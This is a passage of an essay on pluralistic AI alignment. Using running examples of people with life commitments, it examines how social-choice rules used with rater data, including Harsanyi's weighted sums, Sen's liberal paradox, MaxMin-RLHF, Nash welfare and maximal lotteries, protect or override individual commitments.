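Group membership can be a poor guide to what a rater wants, even though it is the easiest thing to record about her. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, note that people with similar demographic backgrounds can differ in meaningful ways. They also use an invented case to show how an accurate average can hide large errors. In one group 80 per cent prefer option A, and in another of the same size 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still predicts the overall figure of 50 per cent perfectly. The same thing could happen within a religious group if half its members keep a strict day of rest and half don't.

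Researchers can study such differences with Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset (2024), because it links each rating to the person who gave it. Kirk's team recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models over 8,011 live conversations. Participants chose the subject of some conversations, and in others the researchers asked them to discuss their values or a controversial issue. Participants also completed a survey about their background and described their values in their own words. Halpern and colleagues cite PRISM among the studies showing that people's ideas of correct behaviour vary with background and culture.

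Much of PRISM covers opinions and what people like in a conversation. The self-descriptions come closer to commitments, since a participant could mention her faith or caring for a relative. But if she rated an answer about religion low, the answer might have conflicted with her faith, or she might just have found it preachy. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether her ratings matched her stated values across several conversations.

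Other sources of disagreement have even less to do with commitments. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Michael Zhang and colleagues, which found that raters often disagreed because a request was unclear, they liked different styles, or one of the answers was a refusal. Brodkey and colleagues, in their main experiment, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then trained a system to serve several overlapping groups well. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. Knowing someone's group therefore helped with coffee, but it would help less with commitments that cut across the groups developers recorded. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the worst-case bound doesn't improve when the recorded information is unrelated to what people want.

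Developers could ask raters to score answers instead of comparing them, so that people could show how strongly they felt, but people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which studied aesthetic judgements, one rater's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at either end of the scale, 1 or 5, ranged from 10 per cent for one rater to 81 per cent for another. If developers took such scores literally, the rater at 81 per cent would seem to care intensely about almost everything. Raters agreed more closely when they made comparisons, with correlations between each person's ranking and the group's ranging from 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Closer agreement is useful if developers want the group's ranking, but a rater with an unusual commitment should disagree with the group when that commitment is at stake.

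Rare commitments may not appear in the data. If one person in a thousand has a commitment, a random sample of 1,500 people has more than a one-in-five chance of including nobody who has it. Far fewer than one in a thousand people have spent decades on a dictionary of a dying language. Developers could collect repeated comparisons, record who made them and measure the intensity of preferences perfectly, and still have no rater like Mira. Her assistant would then have to rely on raters who had never had a project like hers but could understand, once a user described one, why someone wouldn't give it up.

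## If each person's commitments are in their utility function, does adding utilities respect them?

Suppose developers had data on everyone, even people with projects as rare as Mira's, and knew each person's utility function exactly. Mira's function gives the right value to finishing her dictionary, Tomas's to keeping his day of rest and Lena's to looking after her brother at home. A system that adds up these functions seems to leave out nothing that anyone cares about. There is also a famous argument that a rational system can serve several people only by adding their utilities.

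### From unanimity to a sum

The economist John Harsanyi published the argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed three things:

- Each person ranks options by expected utility.
- The system that chooses for them also ranks options by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
- When everyone finds two options equally good, so does the system.

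The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's functions:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each w is a fixed number. Mongin (1994) includes a constant as well, but it makes no difference to any choice. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose two gambles give Mira the same expected utility as each other, and the same is true for everyone else. Everyone finds them equally good, so the system must too. Its score can therefore depend only on the list of people's expected utilities.
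2. Now toss a fair coin between outcomes X and Y. Each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for X and Y. The system also uses expected utility, so its score for the toss is halfway between its scores for X and Y. The same holds for any other odds.
3. Whenever everyone's utilities move part of the way from X to Y, the score therefore moves the same part of the way. This is possible only if the score changes at a constant rate as one person's utility rises, however well off she and the others already are.
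4. That rate is the person's weight, and adding up everyone's contributions gives the formula.

These premises allow a person's utility to have a weight of zero, or even a negative one. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, a footnote by Harsanyi suggested a stronger unanimity premise, that the system must prefer any option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. That premise makes every weight positive.

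Combining utilities in ways other than adding them can go against everyone's wishes. Suppose a system tries to protect people like Mira by scoring each outcome by the utility of whoever does worst. It can give Mira and Lena 4 each for certain, or toss a coin and give one of them 10 and the other 0. The toss gives each an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it. But it always leaves someone with 0, so the system scores it at 0 and picks the certain 4. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about coherent extrapolated volition, argues that any alternative to adding utilities can lead an AI to choose something bad for everyone.

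AI researchers often use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding preferences. Stuart Russell draws on it in *Human Compatible* (2019), which proposes machines whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. He counts anything a person cares about as a preference, including commitments. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as the reason for considering only weighted sums of utilities. Real systems won't meet Harsanyi's conditions perfectly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that his conclusion holds approximately when the unanimity premise nearly holds.

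### Three projects and one grant

Suppose a city uses an AI system to spend a small grant. The system can pay either to store Mira's recordings or for both a carer who helps Lena keep her brother at home and a colleague who covers Tomas's shift on his day of rest. Anyone who gets no help will have to give up their project. Each person values the survival of their own project at 10 and its loss at 0, and doesn't care about the others' projects. With equal weights, storing the recordings scores 10 and helping Lena and Tomas scores 20, so the system helps Lena and Tomas, and Mira has to give up her project.

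Many people would accept that result, since two life projects are at stake against one. But suppose Tomas and Lena no longer need the money, and the alternative is a slightly faster bus for 1,000 strangers, worth 0.02 to each. The bus also scores 20, so the system again ends Mira's project. In both cases the system counts her commitment accurately but doesn't protect it.

A utility of 0.02 for the faster bus means that a stranger with a project worth 10 to her would accept a risk of up to 1 in 500 of losing the project in return for the faster bus. People take small risks of this kind all the time, which gives defenders of summing a strong argument.

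Suppose 1,000 people each have a long-term project worth 10 to them. The city can make the buses slightly faster, which is worth 0.02 to each person, but doing so will end one of the projects, chosen at random. Each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 0.01, so all 1,000 favour the change. A system that refused would go against everyone's wishes. But if it accepts, it must also rank at least one of the 1,000 possible results above doing nothing, because a gamble can't have a higher expected utility than every one of its outcomes. In that result, a particular person loses her life's work so that the others can each gain 0.02.

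Anyone who wants to protect Mira therefore has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises. The most promising candidate is the premise that the system must rank options by expected utility. A city might reasonably let people take a small risk for their own benefit but refuse to impose a guaranteed loss on an identifiable person.

### One total for everyone

Let m be 1 if Mira's project survives and 0 if it doesn't, and let t and l do the same for Tomas's and Lena's. The system's function is then

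U = 10m + 10t + 10l

Mira wants m to be 1, and Lena wants l to be 1. The total depends only on how many of the three letters are 1, so changing m from 1 to 0 and l from 0 to 1 leaves it unchanged, though the change matters a great deal to both women. Each person started with the agent-relative aim of continuing their own project, but the system ends up with the agent-neutral aim of having as many projects as possible survive.

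That may be appropriate for a city, which has no reason of its own to favour Mira over Lena. It is harder to defend when a person has to act on the total. If Lena followed advice based on the total, she would have to leave her brother whenever doing so would let two other carers keep theirs at home. She would then be in the position Williams described in George's case. In *Recent Work on the Limits of Obligation*, Kagan (1984) observes that if people must always do whatever has the best results, there is no limit to what they can be morally required to sacrifice.

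### Would larger weights help?

If the city triples Mira's weight, her dictionary counts for 30 and survives in both examples. But a bus that served more than 1,500 strangers would still outweigh it. Tomas and Lena could ask for the same weight, and if they got it, Mira would lose the three-way choice 30 to 60.

The extra weight would apply to all of Mira's preferences, not just those about the dictionary. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that in Harsanyi's theorem the same weights apply in every situation, so Mira's mild wish for a window seat in the reading room would also count three times as much as anyone else's. If a commitment deserves special treatment, that treatment has to be in her utility function already.

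Unlimited weights create a different problem. If each project has infinite value, saving two is worth no more than saving one, so the system can't choose between them. It could instead give projects lexical priority over convenience. That would protect Mira's project from the bus passengers' convenience, but not from Tomas's and Lena's projects. In a large city, however, almost every decision slightly changes the risk to somebody's life's work, so convenience would hardly ever count, even though most people willingly take such risks for it.

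A limit on how much anyone can lose looks more promising. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise a weighted sum while limiting the harm to each person or group. Suppose the city rules that nobody's expected loss may exceed 5, measured from the survival of their project. The system can't end the dictionary for the sake of the bus, but it can toss a fair coin, which makes Mira's expected loss exactly 5. It would also have to toss a fair coin between Mira and the other two, since any other odds would give somebody an expected loss of more than 5.

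Such a system prefers the toss to either of its possible results, because the limit forbids ending the dictionary for certain and keeping it for certain gives a lower total. No system that ranks options by expected utility could have that preference, so the limit conflicts with Harsanyi's premises. If the coin lands against Mira, the system also needs to honour the result, because if it chose again, it would toss again.

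Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare as an average over all the decisions a system will make. A limit on that average might not save the dictionary if Mira gained enough from the system's other decisions. To protect a commitment, the city would need a limit that applied to the commitment itself.

### Is strength of feeling the right measure?

The examples so far have assumed that how much a project matters to someone determines how strong her claim is. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) rejects this in *Preference and urgency*. He describes a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, and denies that the man's claim to help with the monument is as strong as his claim to help in getting enough to eat.

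Suppose the monument is worth 10 to him and decent food is worth 6. If both cost the same, a system that maximises the sum would provide the monument instead of the food. Scanlon's judgement requires an objective standard of urgency that doesn't depend only on the preferences of the people affected, but he finds the reasons for adopting one inconclusive and possibly circular. *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too* (Bruenig, 2013) rejects Scanlon's argument in a debate about whether to give people cash or goods. Even if the man can ask others only for the price of a decent diet, it isn't obvious that they should stop him from spending the money on the monument.

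The example is a problem for Mira as well as for the defender of summing. Her dictionary resembles the monument more than the food, so an objective standard might give her a weak claim to the city's grant, however much the work means to her. But Scanlon's example is about helping with a project. Someone who thinks the man can't demand free stone might still object if the city demolished his finished monument to build a bus stop. Likewise, Mira's claim that the archive should not destroy the recordings may be stronger than her claim that the city should pay for them.

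In a later lecture, Scanlon questions the common assumption that a single idea of well-being can be the basis for a person's own decisions, for what her friends should promote for her and for how much her interests count in moral argument. Adding utilities requires a single number to play much the same roles. Mira's 10 may describe her own choices perfectly but still be the wrong measure of what strangers owe her.

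### Comparing one person's utility with another's

That 10 also depends on the scale developers choose. Mira would make exactly the same choices if they multiplied every number in her utility function by three, but her dictionary would then count for 30 and outweigh the other two projects. Perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences doesn't show which scale to use, because a utility function represents only how one person ranks options and which risks she would take. Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights either. He thought the weights depended on how far people's utilities could be compared objectively.

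Amartya Sen concluded that Harsanyi's theorems had little to do with utilitarianism. A utilitarian wants to add up well-being, and the utilities in the theorems may not measure it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) disagree with Sen and defend the theorems' relevance. Even if they are right, a developer still has to put different people's utilities on a common scale.

One method sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. If developers apply it only to the options they are comparing, Mira loses 1 point without the grant and each of the 1,000 strangers gains 1 point from the faster bus, so a few minutes' travel counts as much as a life's work. Developers could instead use each person's best and worst possible lives, but they would have to decide which lives count as possible and assume that everyone has the same amount to gain or lose.

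Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights is that an impartial person should choose as though she had an equal chance of becoming anyone in society, which leads her to maximise average utility. But to do this she has to compare being Mira, and having her attachment to the dictionary, with being a bus passenger who has never heard of it. His argument doesn't provide a way to make this comparison.

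The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks interpersonal comparisons of utility are possible. His *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who took the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a unit. That unit might work for comfort on a bus, but it fits commitments less well, because they are often about something other than happiness. If Mira wants her dictionary finished even after her death, finishing it then will not give her any increase in happiness that she can notice.

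Rough comparisons may be enough in many cases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example that nearly everyone would give more weight to one person's severe illness than to another's inconvenience in wearing a mask. Suppose the city knows only that Mira's loss is between 100 and 2,500 times as large as each passenger's gain. With fewer than 100 passengers, it should keep the recordings, and with more than 2,500, it should choose the bus. Between those numbers, the city can't tell which choice has the higher total utility.

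### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's result also requires everyone to agree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that it doesn't extend from known risks to uncertainty, where people may estimate probabilities differently. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what should replace it when an AI system has several owners with different beliefs. He looked for efficient plans, meaning plans that can't be made better for one owner without becoming worse for another, as judged by each owner's own beliefs.

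*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. Under a plan that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer that plan.

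No fixed weights let the robot give both owners an expected utility of 27. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, whatever its colour. If her weight is above two thirds, it gives her the whole cake. In between, it cuts the cake in half. At exactly one third or two thirds, some options tie, but the robot still can't give both owners 27.

An efficient plan instead updates each owner's weight in proportion to

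starting weight × probability the owner gave to what the system has since observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. In effect, they have bet on the colour, and the winner gets more influence.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested this with a simulated agent moving around a grid. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves would always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed each move had a 20 per cent chance of failing. In a world where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the second owner's relative weight by 0.8, so after eight successes it had fallen to about 17 per cent of its starting value, and the agent turned round and headed for goal 1.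 In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had thought this impossible, so her weight immediately dropped to zero.

Such a system has many chances to change course during a long-term project. Suppose Mira and a film club jointly own a system that will run a small archive for decades, starting with equal weights. Every year it observes whether the number of people learning the language has risen or fallen. Mira puts the chance of a fall each year at 40 per cent, and the club puts it at 60 per cent. After ten falls in a row, her weight relative to the club's is (0.4 / 0.6)¹⁰, or about 1/58. Her dictionary is still worth 10 to her, but a gain of 0.18 to the club now outweighs it.

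The system has reduced the weight of Mira's commitment because of a mistake about the number of learners, not because the dictionary matters less to her. One could say that she made a bet and lost, since she accepted the arrangement expecting more good years, and the club would have lost influence if they had come. But people who begin thirty-year projects may well tend to be optimistic, and they would then be prone to losing influence in this way.

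People who lose their bets may also want to withdraw. Desai and colleagues estimated the expectations of goal 2's owner as the agent moved, and these fell sharply once it turned away. Critch and Russell note that such agreements work only if people remain willing to keep them after the bets are settled. They also assume that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but Mira might revise her forecast after talking to the club.

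A system could avoid the bets by using one set of probabilities for everyone. Its weights would then stay fixed, but it would sometimes reject a plan that every owner preferred. For example, it would halve the cake, because that provides 40 units of utility in total and the bet only 30. Mongin and Pivato explain that under uncertainty a system can't in general respect both unanimous preferences between plans and its own expected-utility ranking. Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the cake, and at least one of them must be badly wrong. It seems reasonable for a system to disregard such agreement, and Mira would then not lose influence by being too hopeful.

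### Would a well-informed sum leave projects alone?

A defender of summing could object that the grant example leaves out too much. A system with perfect knowledge would look for other options, such as copying the recordings to cheaper storage and paying for the bus as well. It would also count how people react when a city ends someone's life's work. Many passengers have projects of their own, and they might worry that the city would treat them the same way.

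Suppose worry lowers each passenger's utility by 0.015, leaving a net gain of 0.005 from the faster bus. With 1,000 passengers the total gain is 5, which is less than Mira's loss of 10, so the system keeps the recordings. It would end her project only if there were more than 2,000 passengers. If worry lowered each passenger's utility by 0.02 or more, the system would keep the recordings however many passengers there were.

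This reply can justify very strong protection, but it depends on those figures. If the passengers never found out about the decision, or if few of them had projects that the city could threaten, their worry would barely reduce total utility. The system would then have a reason to act secretly, or to end only projects of a kind that few other people had, such as a dictionary of a dying language. Some passengers might also prefer that Mira's project not exist, and that preference would count against her.

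The defender can add, as Railton did, that the total is a standard for judging actions and not necessarily a method for choosing them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the same distinction for AI, and argues that optimising everyone's preferences at once would be computationally intractable for a single system. Letting people make their own decisions can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than planning centrally. The best way for a system to maximise the total might therefore be to leave Mira with her recordings and let her decide what to do with them.

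But part of that argument is that people usually understand their own projects better than a central planner does, which is a good reason to leave the decisions to them. That reason would disappear if a system had the perfect knowledge assumed here and enough computing power to use it. The system could then identify the cases in which ending a project would raise the total.

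## Can any aggregation rule guarantee people control over their own lives?

A system that maximised total utility would sometimes have reason to end Mira's project. A system could instead give each person the final say on some matters, so that Tomas alone decides whether to work on his day of rest. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) argues that society should let someone have pink walls or sleep on his belly, even if most people would rather he didn't. He then proves that even a very weak guarantee of personal control can conflict with unanimity, the principle that a system shouldn't choose an option when everyone prefers another available option. Economists call this the liberal paradox.

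### Two people and one book

In Sen's example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would get more enjoyment from the thought of Prude reading it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
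|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | No one reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Now compare the options in pairs:

1. "Prude reads it" and "no one reads it" differ only in what Prude reads, so his preference should decide. "No one reads it" wins.
2. "No one reads it" and "Lewd reads it" differ only in what Lewd reads, so his preference should decide. "Lewd reads it" wins.
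3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by unanimity "Prude reads it" wins.

Whatever the system chooses, it either overrules one of the men about his own reading or picks an option when both men prefer another. Sen's theorem shows that no rule, including sums and votes, can handle all combinations of preferences while respecting unanimity and giving at least two people control over at least one pair of options each.

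The same conflict can arise over commitments. Suppose Tomas's brother Pavel has left their faith, and each cares more about what the other does on the day of rest than about what he does himself. Tomas most wants Pavel to keep the day, and Pavel most wants Tomas to stop keeping it. If each man controls his own day, Tomas rests and Pavel works. But both would prefer the reverse, so a rule that follows unanimous preferences would make the believer work and the unbeliever rest. The economist Ben Fine pointed out in 1975 that Sen's example resembles a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does what is best for himself whatever the other does, and both end up with a result they like less than another available one.

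### Does the theorem apply to training on ratings?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem and an older one by the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF, treating raters as voters and a model's outputs as the options. Mishra assumes that each rater can rank all the outputs consistently and that any combination of rankings could occur. Arrow proved that with three or more options, a rule has to follow one person on everything if it always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimity and ranks any two options without considering what people think of a third. Mishra concludes that no single voting rule stands out as the right one for democratic training. He also concludes from Sen's theorem that such training can't guarantee respect for the private ethical preferences of more than one rater.

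He therefore advises developers to disclose their voting rules and to align each system to a particular group of users or a narrow task. For example, they could build a classroom assistant that avoids racist language, but they shouldn't expect it to suit everyone in other ways.

Sen's proof applies to any set of options, including a model's outputs, but Mishra infers too much from it when he writes that any system trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows that no rule avoids the conflict for every possible combination of preferences. If people mostly don't mind how others live, the conflict may never arise. Limiting a system to a smaller group of users doesn't avoid the theorem, which applies to as few as two people, but it helps if those users agree with one another or don't mind how the others live.

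Mishra's example doesn't produce the paradox. Two raters rank three statements: that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, and that its agenda is too complicated for either label. With the rankings he gives, a system can choose "it isn't" without violating unanimity or either rater's control. A conflict would arise only if the rater who wants to deny that the party is fascist ranked "it is fascist" first. Also, what a chatbot tells everyone about a party isn't a private matter like someone's sleeping position.

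Advice to Tomas about his own week is a closer match. But an assistant can advise Tomas to rest and Pavel to work, so it doesn't need to choose one output for both. The conflict returns if raters care what advice other users get, and many may, since they usually rate advice meant for somebody else.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that the equivalence between alignment and voting is "not merely rhetorical", because problems such as sensitivity to near-copies of an option carry over. That is fair for RLHF's link with the Borda rule, which is exact under ideal conditions. The sensitivity to near-copies also shows how RLHF avoids Arrow's theorem, since adding a reworded answer can reverse the order of two others. Sen's conditions fit less well, because RLHF doesn't give any rater control over anything and thousands of raters will rarely be unanimous.

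Even when everyone agrees, the trained model may not respect that agreement. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as voters. In one of their constructions, all the voters agree about one pair of answers, but two-thirds disagree with the other third about every other pair. A reward model with limited flexibility uses that flexibility to fit the disputed pairs and gets the agreed pair wrong. This can happen with polynomial reward functions of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. In an idealised setting, where comparisons are spread evenly over all the ways answers can differ, the simplest reward models do respect unanimity. Developers might therefore fix part of the problem by choosing their comparisons carefully, but that would not give any rater control over her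 own life.

### Ways out of the paradox

*The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) covers two of the main debates among economists and philosophers about Sen's theorem, from the first replies in 1971 to an exchange in 1996.

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude has a right not to read the book, but if he uses it, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Gibbard's rule therefore treats Prude as waiving his right. Prude reads the book, and both men prefer this to Lewd reading it. This arrangement would require someone to check that Prude read the book.

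By the same reasoning, Tomas would trade his day of rest for Pavel's. Tomas may well prefer that trade to each brother controlling his own day, but still believe he has no right to trade away a day that belongs to God. A system that inferred from his preferences that he had waived his right would break his commitment on his behalf. If it waited for him to agree, it would protect the commitment but sometimes leave both brothers with a result they like less.

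Nozick answered in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights limit the options before anyone votes. Prude and Lewd each decide what to read, and a vote can cover only what remains open after that. Lewd reads the book, although both men would have preferred Prude to read it. A rule against deleting the basis of someone's life's work would likewise remove the deletion of Mira's recordings from the options. But somebody has to decide in advance what belongs to whom. That is easy for Tomas's free day, and much harder for recordings that Mira needs and a public archive owns.

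Later theorists, including Peter Gärdenfors and Robert Sugden, developed this idea by treating rights as permissions to act, like the moves available to each player in a game. Suppose two neighbours can each paint their own front door red or blue. One wants the doors to match and the other wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them will wish he had picked the other colour, yet each has full control over his own door. For an AI system, such a right could be an instruction it has to follow. If Tomas tells his assistant to keep the day clear, it does so, even if most raters would have advised him to work.

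Sen preferred to weaken unanimity. In "Liberty, Unanimity and Rights" (1976), he points out that people may not want all their preferences to count. Lewd might want Prude to read the book but also think that the choice is Prude's, and so ask others to ignore his wish. Then no unanimous preference conflicts with the two men's rights, and Lewd can read the book himself. Sen proved that one person who respects everyone's rights in this way is enough to avoid the conflict.

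### Preferences about other people

Lewd can withdraw his own preference, but a system that learned from thousands of people might have to decide for them which preferences to ignore. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguishes preferences about what someone will have or do herself (personal) from preferences about what other people get (external). He argues that a government that justifies its policies by adding up preferences should leave out the external ones. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some residents who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts these residents' wishes, each swimmer's preference counts more than a theatregoer's because other people think well of swimmers.

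Harsanyi excluded fewer preferences. His theorem leads to a sum of everyone's utilities, but he argued in "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977) that the sum should leave out antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, which gives nobody a reason to help one person hurt another. His rule would exclude the hostile preferences in Williams's example of the prejudiced majority. But it might also exclude some commitments that Williams would want to keep, if they involved bitter opposition to somebody.

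Other commitments that concern other people fare differently under the two filters:

| Wish | Leaving out external preferences | Leaving out antisocial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas wants to keep his own day of rest | Counts | Counts |
| Lena wants her brother to be well and happy at home | Doesn't count | Counts |
| A missionary wants his neighbours to share his faith | Doesn't count | Counts |
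| A rater wants to stop Tomas practising his religion, out of hatred | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Dworkin's filter would count Lena's wish to spend her days looking after her brother, because that wish is about her own life. But it would drop her wish that he be well, even though that is why she looks after him. Dworkin could reply that the sum already includes the brother's own preferences, and that he shouldn't get more support than someone without a devoted sister. That reply seems right when a city is allocating carers, but wrong when an assistant is advising Lena, because the assistant would have to treat looking after him as just something she likes to do.

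Harsanyi's filter causes the opposite problem with the missionary. He bears no malice towards his neighbours and may sincerely want to save them, so the filter counts his wish to convert them even if they all want him to leave them alone. A large enough group of missionaries could then outweigh the people they hoped to convert.

Rights to act handle both cases better. The missionary may knock on doors, and his neighbours may close them. Lena may offer to care for her brother at home, and he may decline. Each can pursue their commitment, but neither is guaranteed success, because it depends partly on somebody else.

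Even ordinary attachments can produce Sen's conflict. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, describes Alice, who would rather marry Bob than Charlie. Bob would like to stay single, but would rather marry Alice than see her marry Charlie. If Bob uses his right to stay single and Alice marries Charlie, Alice and Bob would both have preferred to marry each other. The website attributes such conflicts to "meddlesome" preferences. That describes Bob's wish to keep Alice from marrying Charlie, but not Alice's wish to marry Bob, although hers also concerns another person's life.

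A system would also have trouble applying either filter to ratings, because they don't show why a rater disliked an answer.

### Helping whoever is worst off

Rights and filters require someone to decide which matters are each person's own business. Other rules are meant to give minorities more influence without that decision. The maximin rule selects the option under which the worst-off person does best. Applied to individuals, it can protect one person's commitment from any number of small gains to others. Suppose the numbers now measure how well each person's life goes as a whole. If the city drops Mira's recordings to speed up the buses, she falls from 10 to 1 and each passenger rises from 10 to 10.02. The lowest score is 10 if the city keeps the recordings and 1 if it drops them, so under maximin the city keeps them, even with a million passengers.

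But maximin protects whoever is worst off, who may not be the person with a commitment. Suppose a seriously ill passenger has the lowest score either way, 0.5 if the city keeps the recordings and 0.52 if it drops them for the faster bus. Maximin would then end Mira's life's work to raise one person's score by 0.02. It also rewards people who exaggerate how badly off they are.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built a version for language models that works with groups of raters. Developers choose the number of groups and start with a reward model for each. The program assigns every rater to the group whose reward model best predicts her choices, retrains each reward model on its own group's choices, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains one language model for everyone. At each stage of this training, it finds the group whose reward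 model gives the language model the lowest score and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20 per cent wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

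A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8 per cent of one group's choices and 70.4 per cent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 71.6 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues then had GPT-4 compare trained models with the original Tulu2-7B. Judged by the minority's standards across three pairs of groups, ordinary RLHF on the ten-to-one data beat the original 45 to 46 per cent of the time, while MaxMin-RLHF beat it 56 to 60 per cent of the time.

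That comparison probably overstates the advantage of MaxMin-RLHF, which seems to have learned from groups of equal size. Ordinary RLHF with equal groups came within 2 to 8 percentage points of it by the same group's standards. The test had only 50 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. *MPO* (2025) also criticises this approach for unstable training and heavy computing demands, and proposes a method that needs less computation.

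These experiments tested preferences that can be satisfied together, since a review can be both positive and short. They don't show what would happen with incompatible commitments. For example, a single weekly plan can't both include and exclude work on Tomas's day of rest. The method also wouldn't protect someone like Mira, because it would put her in whichever group best predicted her ratings, probably with people who had no such project, and then use only the score for the whole group.

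### Multiplying utilities

Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Suppose one policy gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal. But for each pair of people, one from each half, the products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 3 × 1 = 3, so Nash welfare favours the equal policy, as does maximin. If the better-off half got 5 instead of 3, the second product would be 5 × 1 = 5. Nash welfare would then favour the unequal policy, while maximin would still favour the equal one.

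Multiplying utilities also removes one difficulty with comparing them. If developers triple all of Mira's numbers, every product triples and the ranking stays the same. They still have to decide what counts as zero, and that choice determines who has a veto. If losing the dictionary puts Mira at 0, the product is 0 however much anyone else gains, so she has a veto, as does anyone else whose utility would fall to 0.

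If Mira's welfare falls from 10 to 1, the product of everyone's welfare shrinks to a tenth. Each passenger who rises from 10 to 10.02 multiplies it by 1.002, so the faster bus wins if at least 1,153 passengers gain, compared with 451 under a simple sum. If 100 people lost projects like Mira's, it would take about 115,000 passengers to outweigh them. Nash welfare gives severe losses more weight than a simple sum does, whether one person or a group suffers them, but enough small gains can still outweigh them unless someone's welfare falls to zero.

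### Lotteries and shares

A maximal lottery chooses an option at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would win more than half of the head-to-head votes against the chosen option on average. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each answer loses to another by two to one, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one-third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this rule for AI. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model directly on comparisons, also uses this rule and, despite its name, doesn't maximise Nash welfare. Halpern and colleagues note that this method achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion, the worst-case loss of average utility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between such rules and AI training are still at the preprint stage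 and not yet settled practice.

When one answer beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery chooses it with probability 1. In the earlier example with reworded answers, "take the shift" beat "keep the day free" by 60 to 40 and "ask for more pay" by 65 to 35, so a maximal lottery would always recommend the shift. Adding reworded copies would no longer change the advice, but people like Tomas would lose the higher ranking that "keep the day free" originally had under the Borda rule. The maximal lottery helps a minority only when no answer has a majority over all the others, and a single person's commitment matters only if the vote is extremely close.

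Proportional representation gives groups influence according to their size, and it works best when there are several places to fill. Suppose 1,000 people vote on which ten collections an archive should keep, and each approves as many as she likes. Under a standard requirement called justified representation, if at least 100 people all approve the same collection, the archive must keep something that at least one of them approves. That could protect a language community with 100 members, but the requirement would apply to Mira on her own only if the archive had at least 1,000 places.

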